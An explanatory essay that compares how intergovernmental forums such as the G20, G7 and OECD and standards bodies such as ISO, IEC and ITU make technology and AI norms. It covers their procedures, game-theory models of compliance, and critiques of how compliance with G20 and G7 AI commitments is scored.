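# Intergovernmental forums and standards bodies as makers of technology norms

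## What forums and standards bodies are, and what counts as a norm taking effect

Intergovernmental forums and standards bodies both make international norms for technology. An intergovernmental forum is a regular meeting of governments, such as the Group of Twenty (G20) or the Group of Seven (G7), that has no founding treaty and no power to make law. Its main product is a declaration, an agreed text that binds governments politically but not legally. A commitment is a single promise in a declaration that somebody can later check against a government's conduct.

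A standards body is an organisation that writes technical standards by an agreed procedure. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements, methods or definitions. Firms may ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

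Intergovernmental forums and standards bodies both now produce texts on artificial intelligence. In 2023 the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) counts both codes of conduct and standards as "soft law", but governments produced the G7 code and experts produced the ISO/IEC standard, by very different procedures.

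### How a G20 declaration comes about

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, and national leaders have met since the financial crisis of 2008. Its members are nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no offices or staff, and it decides by consensus. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*, its agreements lack the force of international law and depend on each state's political will to carry them out.

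One G20 member holds the presidency for a year, hosts the meetings and proposes the priorities. Negotiation runs through two channels, one led by finance ministries and central banks and the other by sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, who negotiate the summit text over the year. *The G20*, from the South African foreign policy institute SAIIA, puts the total at more than 100 meetings of officials. In 2026, under the American presidency, the sherpas held their third meeting in Washington around the start of October to work on a draft for the Miami summit of 14–15 December, as Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) reported. Ten days before the summit, a Russian diplomat said that members still disagreed over some sections, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026).

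The G20 has no secretariat, so it needs other ways to keep track of what it agreed and prepare what comes next. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, a study of the G20's structure, names as substitutes the sherpas and the "troika", in which the previous, current and next presidencies work together. The G20 also uses staff work from organisations such as the International Monetary Fund. In 2009 it set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate work on financial markets, which The Conversation's *What makes the G20 a force for global good?* cites as an example of how the group enlists outside resources.

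These arrangements give the chair wide discretion. The United States cut the 2026 agenda to four working groups and did not invite South Africa, the previous president, which broke the troika. Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* warns that this could make the group more dependent on each presidency's preferences. When members cannot agree, the presidency can publish a chair's statement instead. The chair's statement from the September 2026 finance ministers' meeting records China's objections to several paragraphs. Members did agree on technology that month, in the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies.

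Even the meaning of consensus is disputed. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 and, according to South African officials, pressed them not to adopt a declaration in its absence (Sasipornkarn 2025, *G20 adopts declaration despite US boycott*). The officials also said that Argentina left the talks just as envoys were about to adopt the draft (Aaj TV, *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition*). South Africa issued the text anyway and spoke of "overwhelming consensus". Kirton (2025), in *The Substantial Performance of the G20’s 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, calls it a consensus declaration, while the Argentine Foreign Ministry, in *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (2025), calls it a breach of the consensus rule. The G20 has no charter to settle the point and no body Argentina could appeal to.

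No G20 body can penalise a government that breaks a commitment, which is part of the appeal. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British-based research programme, observes that non-binding instruments carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance, which makes them quicker to adopt and draws in more participants.

### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 works in much the same way, with a rotating presidency, sherpas and no secretariat. Its members are seven advanced democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU takes part. A smaller, more like-minded group can usually agree on more, though its texts represent the views of fewer countries.

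The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also brings governments together, but it is not a forum in the sense used here, because it has a founding treaty, a governing Council and a permanent staff. According to the OECD's page of legal instruments, the Council can adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member except those that abstain at the time. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) distinguishes these from the Council's Recommendations, which do not bind in international law. The OECD's best-known texts on technology are Recommendations, including the guidelines on privacy and cross-border data flows and the AI Principles of 2019. By the International Chamber of Commerce's count in 2025, all 38 members, the EU and nine other countries have formally adhered to the AI Principles.

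An OECD Recommendation, then, is legally no stronger than a G20 declaration, but the two differ in what happens afterwards. The OECD keeps its instruments in a public compendium and has staff who can follow them up, while a G20 presidency ends after twelve months. The G7 has used this OECD capacity for its AI code of conduct. Companies that want to show how they follow the code report through a framework that the OECD runs.

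### How an ISO or IEC standard comes about

ISO and IEC are associations of national standards bodies. They define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (full passage quoted in Roberts and Ziosi, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). Since 2026 the two organisations have, for the first time, followed a single rulebook, *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026).

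For each committee, a national body chooses whether to be a participating member, which must vote and contribute, or an observer, which may comment. Participating members appoint experts to working groups, which draft the standards. These experts act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent the member that appointed them. Each country has one vote in joint ISO and IEC committees, including SC 42, the subcommittee that writes international AI standards.

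| Stage | What happens | Time limit and test |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start work | 12 weeks as a rule; two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five (depending on the committee's size) must name experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Lasts until the experts reach consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft; the chair judges whether consensus exists |
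| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and may propose changes | 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks; same test as at enquiry |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, or nearly nine months, not counting drafting time. A committee can shorten the process by skipping the committee stage, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one extension of up to 12 months allowed. For a subject that is still developing, a committee can publish a Technical Specification, which needs fewer rounds.

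The ISO/IEC rulebook defines consensus as "general agreement" in which no significant group among those affected sustains its objections on a matter of substance. Unanimity is not required. The committee's leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but objectors have no veto. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle whether a draft moves on, and the losing side can appeal.

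The double test at the voting stages protects both the participating members and the national bodies as a whole. If 30 participating members vote, with 21 in favour and nine against, the draft has 70% support and passes the first part. If another 20 national bodies vote and four are against, 13 of the 50 votes are negative, or 26%, and the draft fails the second part. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. ISO/IEC 29500, the standard for Microsoft's Office Open XML document format, failed its first vote in September 2007. After a meeting to resolve comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes, and it passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against, Quality Digest reported.

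Under this rule, the Johannesburg declaration would have passed easily, with two of 21 members opposed. Unlike the G20, ISO and IEC have a written rule for deciding when an objection is no longer enough to stop a text. Their procedure is less open about participation. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, found very little public data on who proposes a standard and who helps draft it.

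### Where the division blurs

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations, but some of their national members are part of the state, so a civil servant may cast a country's vote on a technical standard. ISO's American and German members are private non-profit bodies, while its Chinese member is a government agency and its Japanese member is part of the economy ministry.

The ITU is more plainly both an intergovernmental forum and a standards body. It is a United Nations agency with a founding treaty and governments as its member states. Roberts and Ziosi count it with ISO and IEC as one of the "Big Three" standards bodies that the World Trade Organization formally recognises. Companies can join its standards work as sector members, and study groups of government and company delegates write the drafts. Most purely technical drafts take a fast route and become standards if they attract no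 comments in a final call. Drafts with regulatory or policy implications take a slower route, which includes a formal consultation of governments, and are approved only if no member state present objects. The ITU calls its standards "Recommendations", the same word the OECD uses for a statement of policy. They too are voluntary until a country adopts them into law.

Under ISO/IEC rules, intergovernmental organisations can also apply for "liaison" status, which lets them see committee documents and comment, but not vote. An applicant must be a legal entity and supply its statutes. The OECD can meet these requirements, but the G20 cannot because it has no statutes.

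### Three senses of "binding"

People who call a norm binding, or dismiss it as non-binding, may have different things in mind.

A norm is *legally binding* when a court or regulator can hold a party to it. An OECD Decision is legally binding on member states. A technical standard is not binding on its own, but a law or contract can give it legal force. Trade law and European law do this in different ways.

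A norm is *politically binding* when a government has promised other governments that it will follow the norm and would face embarrassment or lose trust if it didn't. G20 and G7 declarations are designed to bind only in this way. The consequences depend on whether anyone notices the breach and whether the other governments care, and a change of leadership can nearly eliminate them.

A norm is *binding in practice through markets* when firms are free to ignore it but lose business if they do. Large buyers can demand certificates from their suppliers, and public agencies can write a standard into their purchasing terms. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this pressure will be as strong for AI as in some other industries. Customers in many sectors use the same general-purpose model, so no single buyer has much influence over the developer.

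A text can gain a new kind of force even if its wording stays the same. ISO/IEC 42001 was voluntary when it was published, but it is now close to compulsory for a supplier whose main customer insists on a certificate.

### Three levels of effect

Claims that a norm "worked" need the same care, because they can mean three things. The weakest claim is that an institution adopted a text. A stronger one is that governments or firms changed their conduct because of it. The strongest is that the problem that prompted the text shrank.

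The G20's 2021 Rome summit shows the difference between agreeing on a text and changing conduct. Leaders agreed to end public financing for most new coal power plants abroad, but conduct would have changed only if governments stopped lending. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Germany and other members later went back on promises to stop financing fossil fuel projects overseas. The Rome text also left out coal use at home, so a government could have fully kept its word while its own emissions from coal rose.

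The same ladder applies to standards. For example, a committee publishes ISO/IEC 42001, a company changes how it tests and approves AI systems, and fewer people come to harm. Evidence often concerns uptake, which falls between the first two steps and means the use of a norm in laws, contracts, certificates or company practice. Uptake is a reasonable sign that conduct has changed, but a weak one where a company earns a certificate for procedures it already had. It is also hard to count because, according to Roberts and Ziosi, no public dataset shows who has adopted which standards.

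### One rule on AI testing, in two forms

Take the idea that developers should test AI models before releasing them. A declaration might put it like this (both sentences are invented for illustration):

> We encourage developers of advanced AI systems to test them for serious risks before release.

A technical standard might put it this way:

> Before each release, the organisation shall test the model for every hazard in its risk register, using a written procedure, and shall record the results and the name of the person who approved the release.

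| An auditor's question | Declaration | Technical standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | Governments, by encouraging; developers have no duty | Any organisation that claims to meet the standard |
| By when? | No date | Before each release |
| What counts as acting? | A speech, a guideline, a grant or a law | A test result for every hazard in the register |
| Which records can the auditor inspect? | Whatever the government has published | The register, the procedure, the dated results and the approval |
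| What counts as failure? | Doing nothing at all, or discouraging tests | A missing result, or one dated after release |

In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. Even so, an auditor could tick every item in the right-hand column for a dangerous model, because the company writes its own risk register and the sentence sets no minimum score for the model. To add a minimum score, the experts in the working group would have to agree on how to measure the hazard and how much of it is acceptable.

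The form of a text does not determine how precise it is, either. Governments could promise in a declaration to require such tests by law before a given date, and anyone could check whether they had. Some standards give an auditor little to verify. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risks, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that independent auditors can check.

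## Theories of when a declaration or a standard changes behaviour

A precise text makes breaches easier to spot, but how often parties commit them depends largely on what they gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations. In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by breaking a rule whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone kept it.

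### Choosing a common format

Suppose two states must each choose a technical format, A or B, for the same kind of equipment. If the formats match, the equipment works across the border and both states gain. State 1's firms know format A better, and State 2's firms know B better. The table gives State 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | State 2 chooses A | State 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
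| **State 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both states use A, neither gains by switching alone. State 2 would rather have both use B, but if it switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. The same logic holds if both use B. States therefore keep to an agreed standard without inspections or penalties.

The harder part is reaching an agreement. If the states can't talk, each may choose at random, picking its favourite format three times in five. The formats then match only 48% of the time, and each state earns 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both used the other's favourite. Any believable announcement of a single format removes this loss. A declaration could do that as well as a standard if it described the format in enough detail for engineers to build to it.

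Coordination failures can do serious harm even when nobody wants them. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes a fire that destroyed much of Baltimore in the early twentieth century. Fire companies came from as far away as New York, but most stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants.

Installed equipment can keep states from adopting a common format. Suppose each state has already built equipment for its own format, and switching costs 2.5. State 2 would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by moving to A, so it keeps B and earns 0. State 1 keeps A for the same reason. State 1 could pay State 2 to switch, and any payment between 0.5 and 3 would leave both better off, but neither a declaration nor a standard provides that money.

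A standard sustains itself only after the parties have switched to it. Countries still use different electrical plugs, and according to Büthe and Mattli, a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets throughout many countries. They also report that American and European regulators kept using different crash-test dummies after both sides took part in agreeing on a common one in 2004.

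### Restraint that each side would like to escape

In the second game, each state can restrain itself or defect. For example, the states might have agreed to make their AI developers finish safety tests before release, but each could gain a lead by letting its own developers skip them.

| | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

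If State 2 restrains itself, State 1 gets 3 by also restraining itself and 5 by defecting. If State 2 defects, State 1 gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by defecting. State 1 does better by defecting in both cases, and State 2 faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A promise alone doesn't help, because a state that plans to defect gains most when the other side believes its promise.

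A penalty can change the result. Let *p* be the probability that others detect a defection and *F* the penalty they then impose, in the same units as the payoffs. A state that defects against a restrained partner now earns 5 − *pF* on average. Restraint pays better when

5 − *pF* < 3, which means *pF* > 2.

The penalty must exceed 20 at 10% detection, 4 at 50%, and about 2.2 at 90%. Better monitoring can therefore partly substitute for harsher punishment, but even perfect detection achieves nothing without a penalty.

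In this game, weak enforcement may restrain only some of the parties. If *pF* is 1.5, a state earns 3.5 by defecting against a restrained partner but −0.5 by defecting against another defector. The stable result is that one state defects while the other holds back.

States can penalise a breach themselves, without a court. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses repeated dealings as a source of discipline, along with changes to the payoffs. Suppose each state threatens to defect for good after a breach, and a defector who is caught gains 2 once, then loses 2 in every later round. If breaches are always detected, the threat deters any government that values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If only half are detected, the government must value the next round at least two-thirds as much.

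Guzman (2003) lists a formal treaty, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as three tools that make a promise more credible by making it more damaging to break. A G20 declaration usually has monitoring at most. An ISO standard makes breaches easier to detect, but a customer, regulator or court has to impose the penalty.

### Which game a norm belongs to

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, use the same two games to explain why the mix of public and private rule-making varies by problem. They also distinguish effects that arise physically or through technology from effects that arise from public policy. The examples in this table are illustrations that do not come from their paper.

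| | Coordination problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical or technological effects** | Plugs, file formats | Pollution that crosses borders |
| **Effects of public policy** | Customs forms that every port accepts | Lax bank rules that attract business from abroad |

By this logic, private standards bodies should do well with file formats, because firms want their formats to be compatible and have the technical knowledge. Cross-border pollution needs more public authority, because a firm that complies bears a cost while outsiders receive much of the benefit.

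Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states nearly always have to bargain over which agreement to adopt, and that in most cases they must then enforce it. Fearon therefore objects to the way earlier theorists assigned each problem to a single type of game, treating product standards as coordination and arms control as a prisoner's dilemma. Many safety standards involve both bargaining and enforcement. Laboratories all benefit from using the same test method, which is a matter of coordination, but each company would save money by running the test carelessly.

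Fearon also found that a long future makes cheating less attractive, because the cheat has more to lose, but makes states bargain harder. In the format game, suppose State 2 can get B instead of A by holding out for one round. It loses 2 from the delay and gains 1 in each later round. Holding out therefore leaves State 2 worse off by 1 if the format lasts two rounds, but better off by 17 if it lasts twenty. Long disputes in a standards committee may therefore be a sign that the members expect the result to last.

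### Hard law and soft law

Scholars of international law often grade an agreement on how far it legally obliges the parties, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a third party to interpret and apply it. Hard law is binding and precise and gives a court or similar body real authority. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these measures. Calling both G20 declarations and ISO standards "soft" obscures their main difference, which is precision. Most G20 declarations are weak on all three measures, whereas an ISO standard can be as precise as a regulation.

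Governments often have good reasons to choose soft law, which is quicker to agree, leaves them more control over their own policy and is easier to revise as they learn. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, note that soft law is enough for a simple coordination problem, where the parties need only a common point of reference. For other problems they propose a "loss avoidance" theory. International penalties often hurt the violator more than they help the victim, so harder law deters more breaches but makes each remaining breach more harmful to the group as a whole.

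If governments break a rule by accident in one year out of ten, and each penalty destroys 5 units of value without compensating anyone, the penalty destroys an average of 0.5 units a year, even if it stops every deliberate breach. In the restraint game, where mutual restraint is worth 2 units more to each state than mutual defection, the states are still better off with the penalty. If restraint were worth only 0.2 units more to each, they would do better with a softer rule and some cheating.

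Soft law can also undermine hard law. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, criticise earlier work for treating the two almost entirely as alternatives or complements, and show that they often work against each other. A government that dislikes a binding rule made in one venue can promote a looser text on the same subject in another. If this happens often, rules could become weaker as the number of declarations and standards grows.

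### Who gets the standard they prefer

The format game leaves open whether the states settle on A or B. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, discusses the political scientist Jack Knight's argument that power has more effect than most economists think on which social rules emerge from such games. (The title refers to the game's old textbook name.) For example, if State 1's home market is so large that it earns 2.5 even when the formats don't match, it has no reason to accept B, which would bring it only 2. State 2 still earns nothing from a mismatch, so it adopts A. The agreement is voluntary and benefits both states, but State 1's large market determines the format.

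The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a similar argument about global communications in 1991. He held that states mostly disagreed about which of several beneficial arrangements to choose, and that national power explained the results. For radio broadcasting and remote sensing, governments disagreed on basic principles and power was lopsided, so no common regime formed. They created regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, and the rules changed as the balance of power shifted.

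Büthe and Mattli agree that power matters, but they argue that firms win in ISO and IEC when their country's own standards system fits the international one. The United States has several hundred standards organisations that compete with one another, sell their standards for income and keep news of international work for their members. A European country usually has a single national body, structured like ISO, that passes this news to firms and combines their views into one position.

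Countries need to hear about a proposed standard early because ISO and IEC committees settle its scope first and don't normally return to it. They also need a single position, since committees try to accommodate a country's technical objections, and a delegation makes its case poorly when its members contradict one another.

To test this, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in 2001–02 at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The firms worked in chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. About 32% responded, giving 1,385 replies.

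| What firms reported | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Standards will increasingly be international | 87% | 95% |
| Standards *should* be international first and foremost | 52% | 93% |
| They know of a new standard by the public enquiry stage | Under 70% | 83% |
| They often ask their national standards body to act for them | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| They often ask a government department to act for them | 0.2% | 1.6% |

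Büthe and Mattli also found European firms 6.9 percentage points more likely than American firms to be "often" involved in drafting, after allowing for exports, switching costs and other differences. Both European and American firms rated early involvement as the most important reason for success.

The survey results fit poorly with a theory based only on state power, since the United States and Europe were about equally strong and should have been about equally satisfied. They also fit poorly with the view that experts simply look for the best technical answer, because then neither side should feel disadvantaged. Voting in ISO is another possible explanation, since each European country has its own vote and the United States has only one. The survey can't easily separate the effect of those votes from that of well-organised national bodies. It also relied on managers' reports and left out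 software. Comparing first drafts with final texts would show more directly whose preferences won.

### High compliance and shallow promises

By the mid-1990s, several scholars of treaties had noticed that states mostly keep their agreements even though others rarely punish them for breaches. They concluded that most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, so technical help, openness and discussion should work better than penalties.

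Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a good record of compliance may mean only that governments promised little, since governments choose their own agreements. They give the example of a school board member who attends orchestra concerts after a cut in rehearsals, hears very few mistakes and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier music.

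Downs and colleagues propose measuring an agreement's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the agreement. They model two states that each start with a 100% tariff. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if any breach brings two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general reason is that a more ambitious agreement makes cheating more profitable, so it needs a larger penalty. In the restraint game, if the reward for defecting alone rises from 5 to 7, the required value of *pF* doubles from 2 to 4.

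Downs and colleagues then look at actual agreements. The SALT arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced limits that largely matched what both sides already planned, and SALT II allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. In trade, governments made deeper promises and also strengthened enforcement. Under the previous trade system, the losing party in a dispute could block approval of retaliation. The World Trade Organization, created in the 1990s, made that approval nearly automatic.

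The treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms fit the theory less well. They required large cuts but set no formal penalties, and the strategic arms treaty cut warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that comparing these cuts with earlier Soviet behaviour is misleading, because the political system behind that behaviour had disappeared. This answer is only partly convincing, because the missile treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The theory becomes very hard to refute if a change of political direction can always explain why a government kept a deep promise.

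The depth argument still applies to any compliance record, including the scores that researchers give G20 and G7 members. A government that promises to "promote" digital skills and then opens one training centre has complied, but it may have planned the centre years earlier. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation when the parties signed and the trend before that as rough baselines. The same baselines would help to judge whether certification changed what a company does.

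### Orchestration

Forums and standards bodies can also divide the work. Political scientists call it *orchestration* when one organisation pursues a goal by enlisting another that it cannot command. The first offers endorsement, attention or money, and the second contributes expertise and contacts. In the simplest version, leaders at a summit set a goal, and a technical body writes the detailed rules or checks what happens. For example, the G7 uses the OECD to run company reporting on the G7's AI code.

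Forums and technical bodies each supply something the other lacks. Leaders can choose between formats A and B when experts from rival countries are deadlocked, but leaders lack the time and knowledge to write the specification. In the restraint game, a technical body can raise the chance of detection. If its reports raise that chance from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter a violation falls from 20 to 4. The forum still has no penalty of its own to impose beyond embarrassment.

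The lack of command also limits orchestration. The G20 cannot order ISO to write a standard, and the national bodies that vote on new projects may have little interest in the leaders' request. A technical body may also welcome a summit's endorsement for work it had already planned, so crediting the forum would require evidence that the work started, sped up or changed direction after the summit.

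### What would count against each theory

Some findings fit several theories. If most firms adopt an ISO file format, for example, they may want their files to work with other firms' files, or the standard may have described what most of them already did. The table therefore focuses on evidence that would be hard for each theory to explain.

| Theory | Forums | Standards bodies | Evidence against it |
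|---|---|---|---|
| The two games | Declarations work for coordination; restraint needs detection and a penalty | Formats spread without enforcement; costly safety rules need a buyer, regulator or court behind them | Costly restraint that lasts without monitoring, penalties or threats of retaliation |
| Abbott and Snidal on standards | More useful where the public gains and the firm pays | More useful where firms want to match | Private bodies do equally well with both kinds of problem |
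| Guzman and Meyer on soft law | Governments choose declarations where penalties would cost more than they save | Voluntary standards are enough for simple coordination | Governments choose soft law just as often where penalties are cheap and deter well |
| Krasner on power | Texts reflect the wishes of the strongest members | Standards follow the strongest states and change with the balance of power | Weaker states regularly get their preferred version over strong opposition |
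| Büthe and Mattli on national systems | No direct prediction; state power counts for more | Well-coordinated countries win, even against equally powerful ones | Firms from fragmented systems shape final texts just as often, once votes and resources are equal |
| Downs and colleagues on depth | High compliance goes with easy promises | High uptake without enforcement goes with small changes in practice | Many demanding promises that parties keep without enforcement |
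| Orchestration | Goals handed to a capable technical body have more effect than goals left alone | Political backing speeds up or redirects technical work | Similar goals do equally well without a technical partner |

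## Scores of how far governments keep G20 and G7 technology commitments

Two research groups at the University of Toronto rate how far governments keep their summit promises. The G7 Research Group has published compliance reports since 1996, and the G20 Research Group has applied the same method to G20 summits since the first in 2008. Both report high average compliance. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (2026), by John Kirton, who directs the G20 group, reports that G20 members averaged 71% across 447 assessments from 2008 to 2024, and 75% on digital technology. As Downs and colleagues warned, high compliance may only mean that governments promised little, so readers also need to know what each promise was and what counted as keeping it.

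### From a summit text to a percentage

Analysts begin by identifying the commitments in the declaration. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a commitment to be a separate promise that is precise enough to measure, politically binding, about the future and addressed to the members themselves. Whether a statement qualifies depends largely on its verb. "Pledge" and "will" mark a commitment, "welcome" and "note" do not, and "promote" and "support" sometimes do.

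The counting rules are loose enough to affect the totals. The 2020 edition of the Global Governance Program's manual included "must" and "need to" among words that only sometimes marked a commitment, while the 2026 edition lists them with "pledge" and "will". Five of the 2025 G7 commitments listed in *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) come from a single sentence about quantum technology, even though it opens with "We acknowledge".

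A summit produces far more commitments than volunteers can check, so the groups choose a few. They first look for important commitments that together cover a range of subjects and fit the host's priorities. They may then consider whether a government could comply within a year, whether reliable information exists and how easy it would be to write the scoring rule. They chose 13 of the 174 commitments made at the 2024 Rio de Janeiro summit.

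For each chosen commitment, a team defines the key words, often from a dictionary, and writes down what a member must do to earn each score. Analysts then search public sources for relevant actions since the summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. If a thorough search finds nothing, the score is −1. The average score *S* then becomes a percentage:

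percentage = (*S* + 1) / 2

The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives an average score of +0.40 for the 13 Rio commitments, which converts to 70%. A score of 0 converts to 50%, so a commitment gets 50% if every member only partly keeps it, or if half the members keep it and half ignore it. The 70% average therefore does not mean that members kept 70% of their promises.

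The groups publish an interim report partway through the cycle and a final one around the next summit. They also correct scores after publication. The G20 Research Group's *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (2021) first appeared on 28 October 2021, and a version with revised scores followed within two weeks.

### The New Delhi commitment on AI

At New Delhi in September 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". A member that did both earned +1, one that only promoted cooperation earned 0, and one that did neither earned −1. The scoring team read the promise broadly. Continuing an old effort could count as promoting cooperation, and a spoken reaffirmation could count as action. Work on AI governance also counted as cooperation, so one conference could satisfy both halves of the promise.

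In the interim results from Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report*, 18 members had +1, while Argentina and Mexico had 0:

(18 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 0.90

(0.90 + 1) / 2 = 0.95, or 95%

The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) records a final score of +1 for all 20 members, or 100% compliance.

Argentina's entry shows what it took to move from 0 to +1. The interim evidence was a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and a United Nations resolution. The analyst counted this as strong action on cooperation but found none on governance. This was harsh, since the conference had covered guidelines for regulating AI in the region and the written rule did not require strong action.

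The final report gave Argentina a score of +1 after adding several items. Argentina had joined the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and taken part in adopting the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and its lower house had co-hosted a regional summit of parliamentarians. The UN had also passed a second resolution, and G20 ministers had issued two declarations that mentioned AI.

Some of these actions are real diplomatic work, but the list is weak evidence that the New Delhi promise changed anything. Two of the new items date from 2 and 17 May 2024, within the period the interim report covered, so part of the rise came from a fuller search. The analyst's summary also credits Argentina with signing the convention, although the entry records only that the convention was adopted. The UN General Assembly passed both resolutions by consensus, and Australia received credit for the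 same two, so credit for them doesn't show whether a government was active or passive. Counting the ministerial declarations is even odder, because it lets G20 members comply with one G20 declaration by issuing more of them.

### Different rules for similar promises

At the 2021 Rome summit, leaders promised to advance the G20 AI Principles while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups. *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) applied a harder test to this promise, requiring strong action in five areas: research, digital infrastructure and data, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Some of that action had to be aimed at small firms. Declarations of intent and participation in talks did not count as strong action, which would have ruled out much of the evidence cited for Argentina on the New Delhi commitment.

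At Rio, leaders promised to work with digital platforms and others on the platforms' transparency and responsibility. Wu and Kaur scored members on their meetings with platforms and with other interested parties, giving full marks only for evidence of a positive contribution in both. Under that wording, a law forcing platforms to publish their moderation policies would not by itself have earned full marks.

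The table adds a G7 commitment from the 2024 Apulia summit, which Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) assessed in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*.

| Commitment | What full marks required | Members with full marks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 Rome 2021: advance the AI Principles | Strong action in all five areas, some of it for small firms | 10 of 20 | 73% |
| G20 New Delhi 2023: promote cooperation and discussion on AI | Any action on both; spoken support could count | 20 of 20 | 100% |
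| G20 Rio 2024: work with platforms on transparency | A positive contribution in meetings with platforms and with others | 13 of 21 | 79% |
| G7 Apulia 2024: make AI foster equal opportunities at work | At least four strong actions | 7 of 8 | 94% |

The rise from 73% to 100% between Rome and New Delhi is weak evidence that governments became more reliable, because the commitment, the scoring rule and the scoring team all changed. A partner institute in Moscow scored the Rome AI commitment, and the two teams have published separately since New Delhi.

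The rules can also be unclear. For the Rio commitment, the explanatory text gives a 0 for "moderate" action in meetings with both groups, but the scoring guide below it gives a 0 for "weak" action. Argentina scored 0, though much of the evidence concerned personal data or the transparency of government bodies, and an analyst who required evidence of meetings with platforms might have given it −1.

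### The G7 record to 2025

G7 leaders have made 332 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum technology, according to *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* by Nancy Scott, legal adviser to the G7 Research Group and a lawyer at Cisco. The leaders made 271 of these from 2016 onwards, including a record 70 in 2025. The research group's analysts have assessed 22 of the 332 commitments, or about 7%.

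The table shows Scott's yearly results beside those for AI alone. The 2025 figures come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026).

| Summit year | All assessed technology commitments | Assessed AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100% | None |
| 2018 | 75% | 75% (retraining workers) |
| 2019 | 72% | 100% (exploring ways to advance work on AI) |
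| 2021 | No figure given | 94% (rallying partners around a shared approach) |
| 2023 | 97% | 100% (setting up the Hiroshima AI Process) |
| 2024 | 94% | 94% (equal opportunities at work) |
| 2025 | 91% | 88% (small firms), 88% (energy) |

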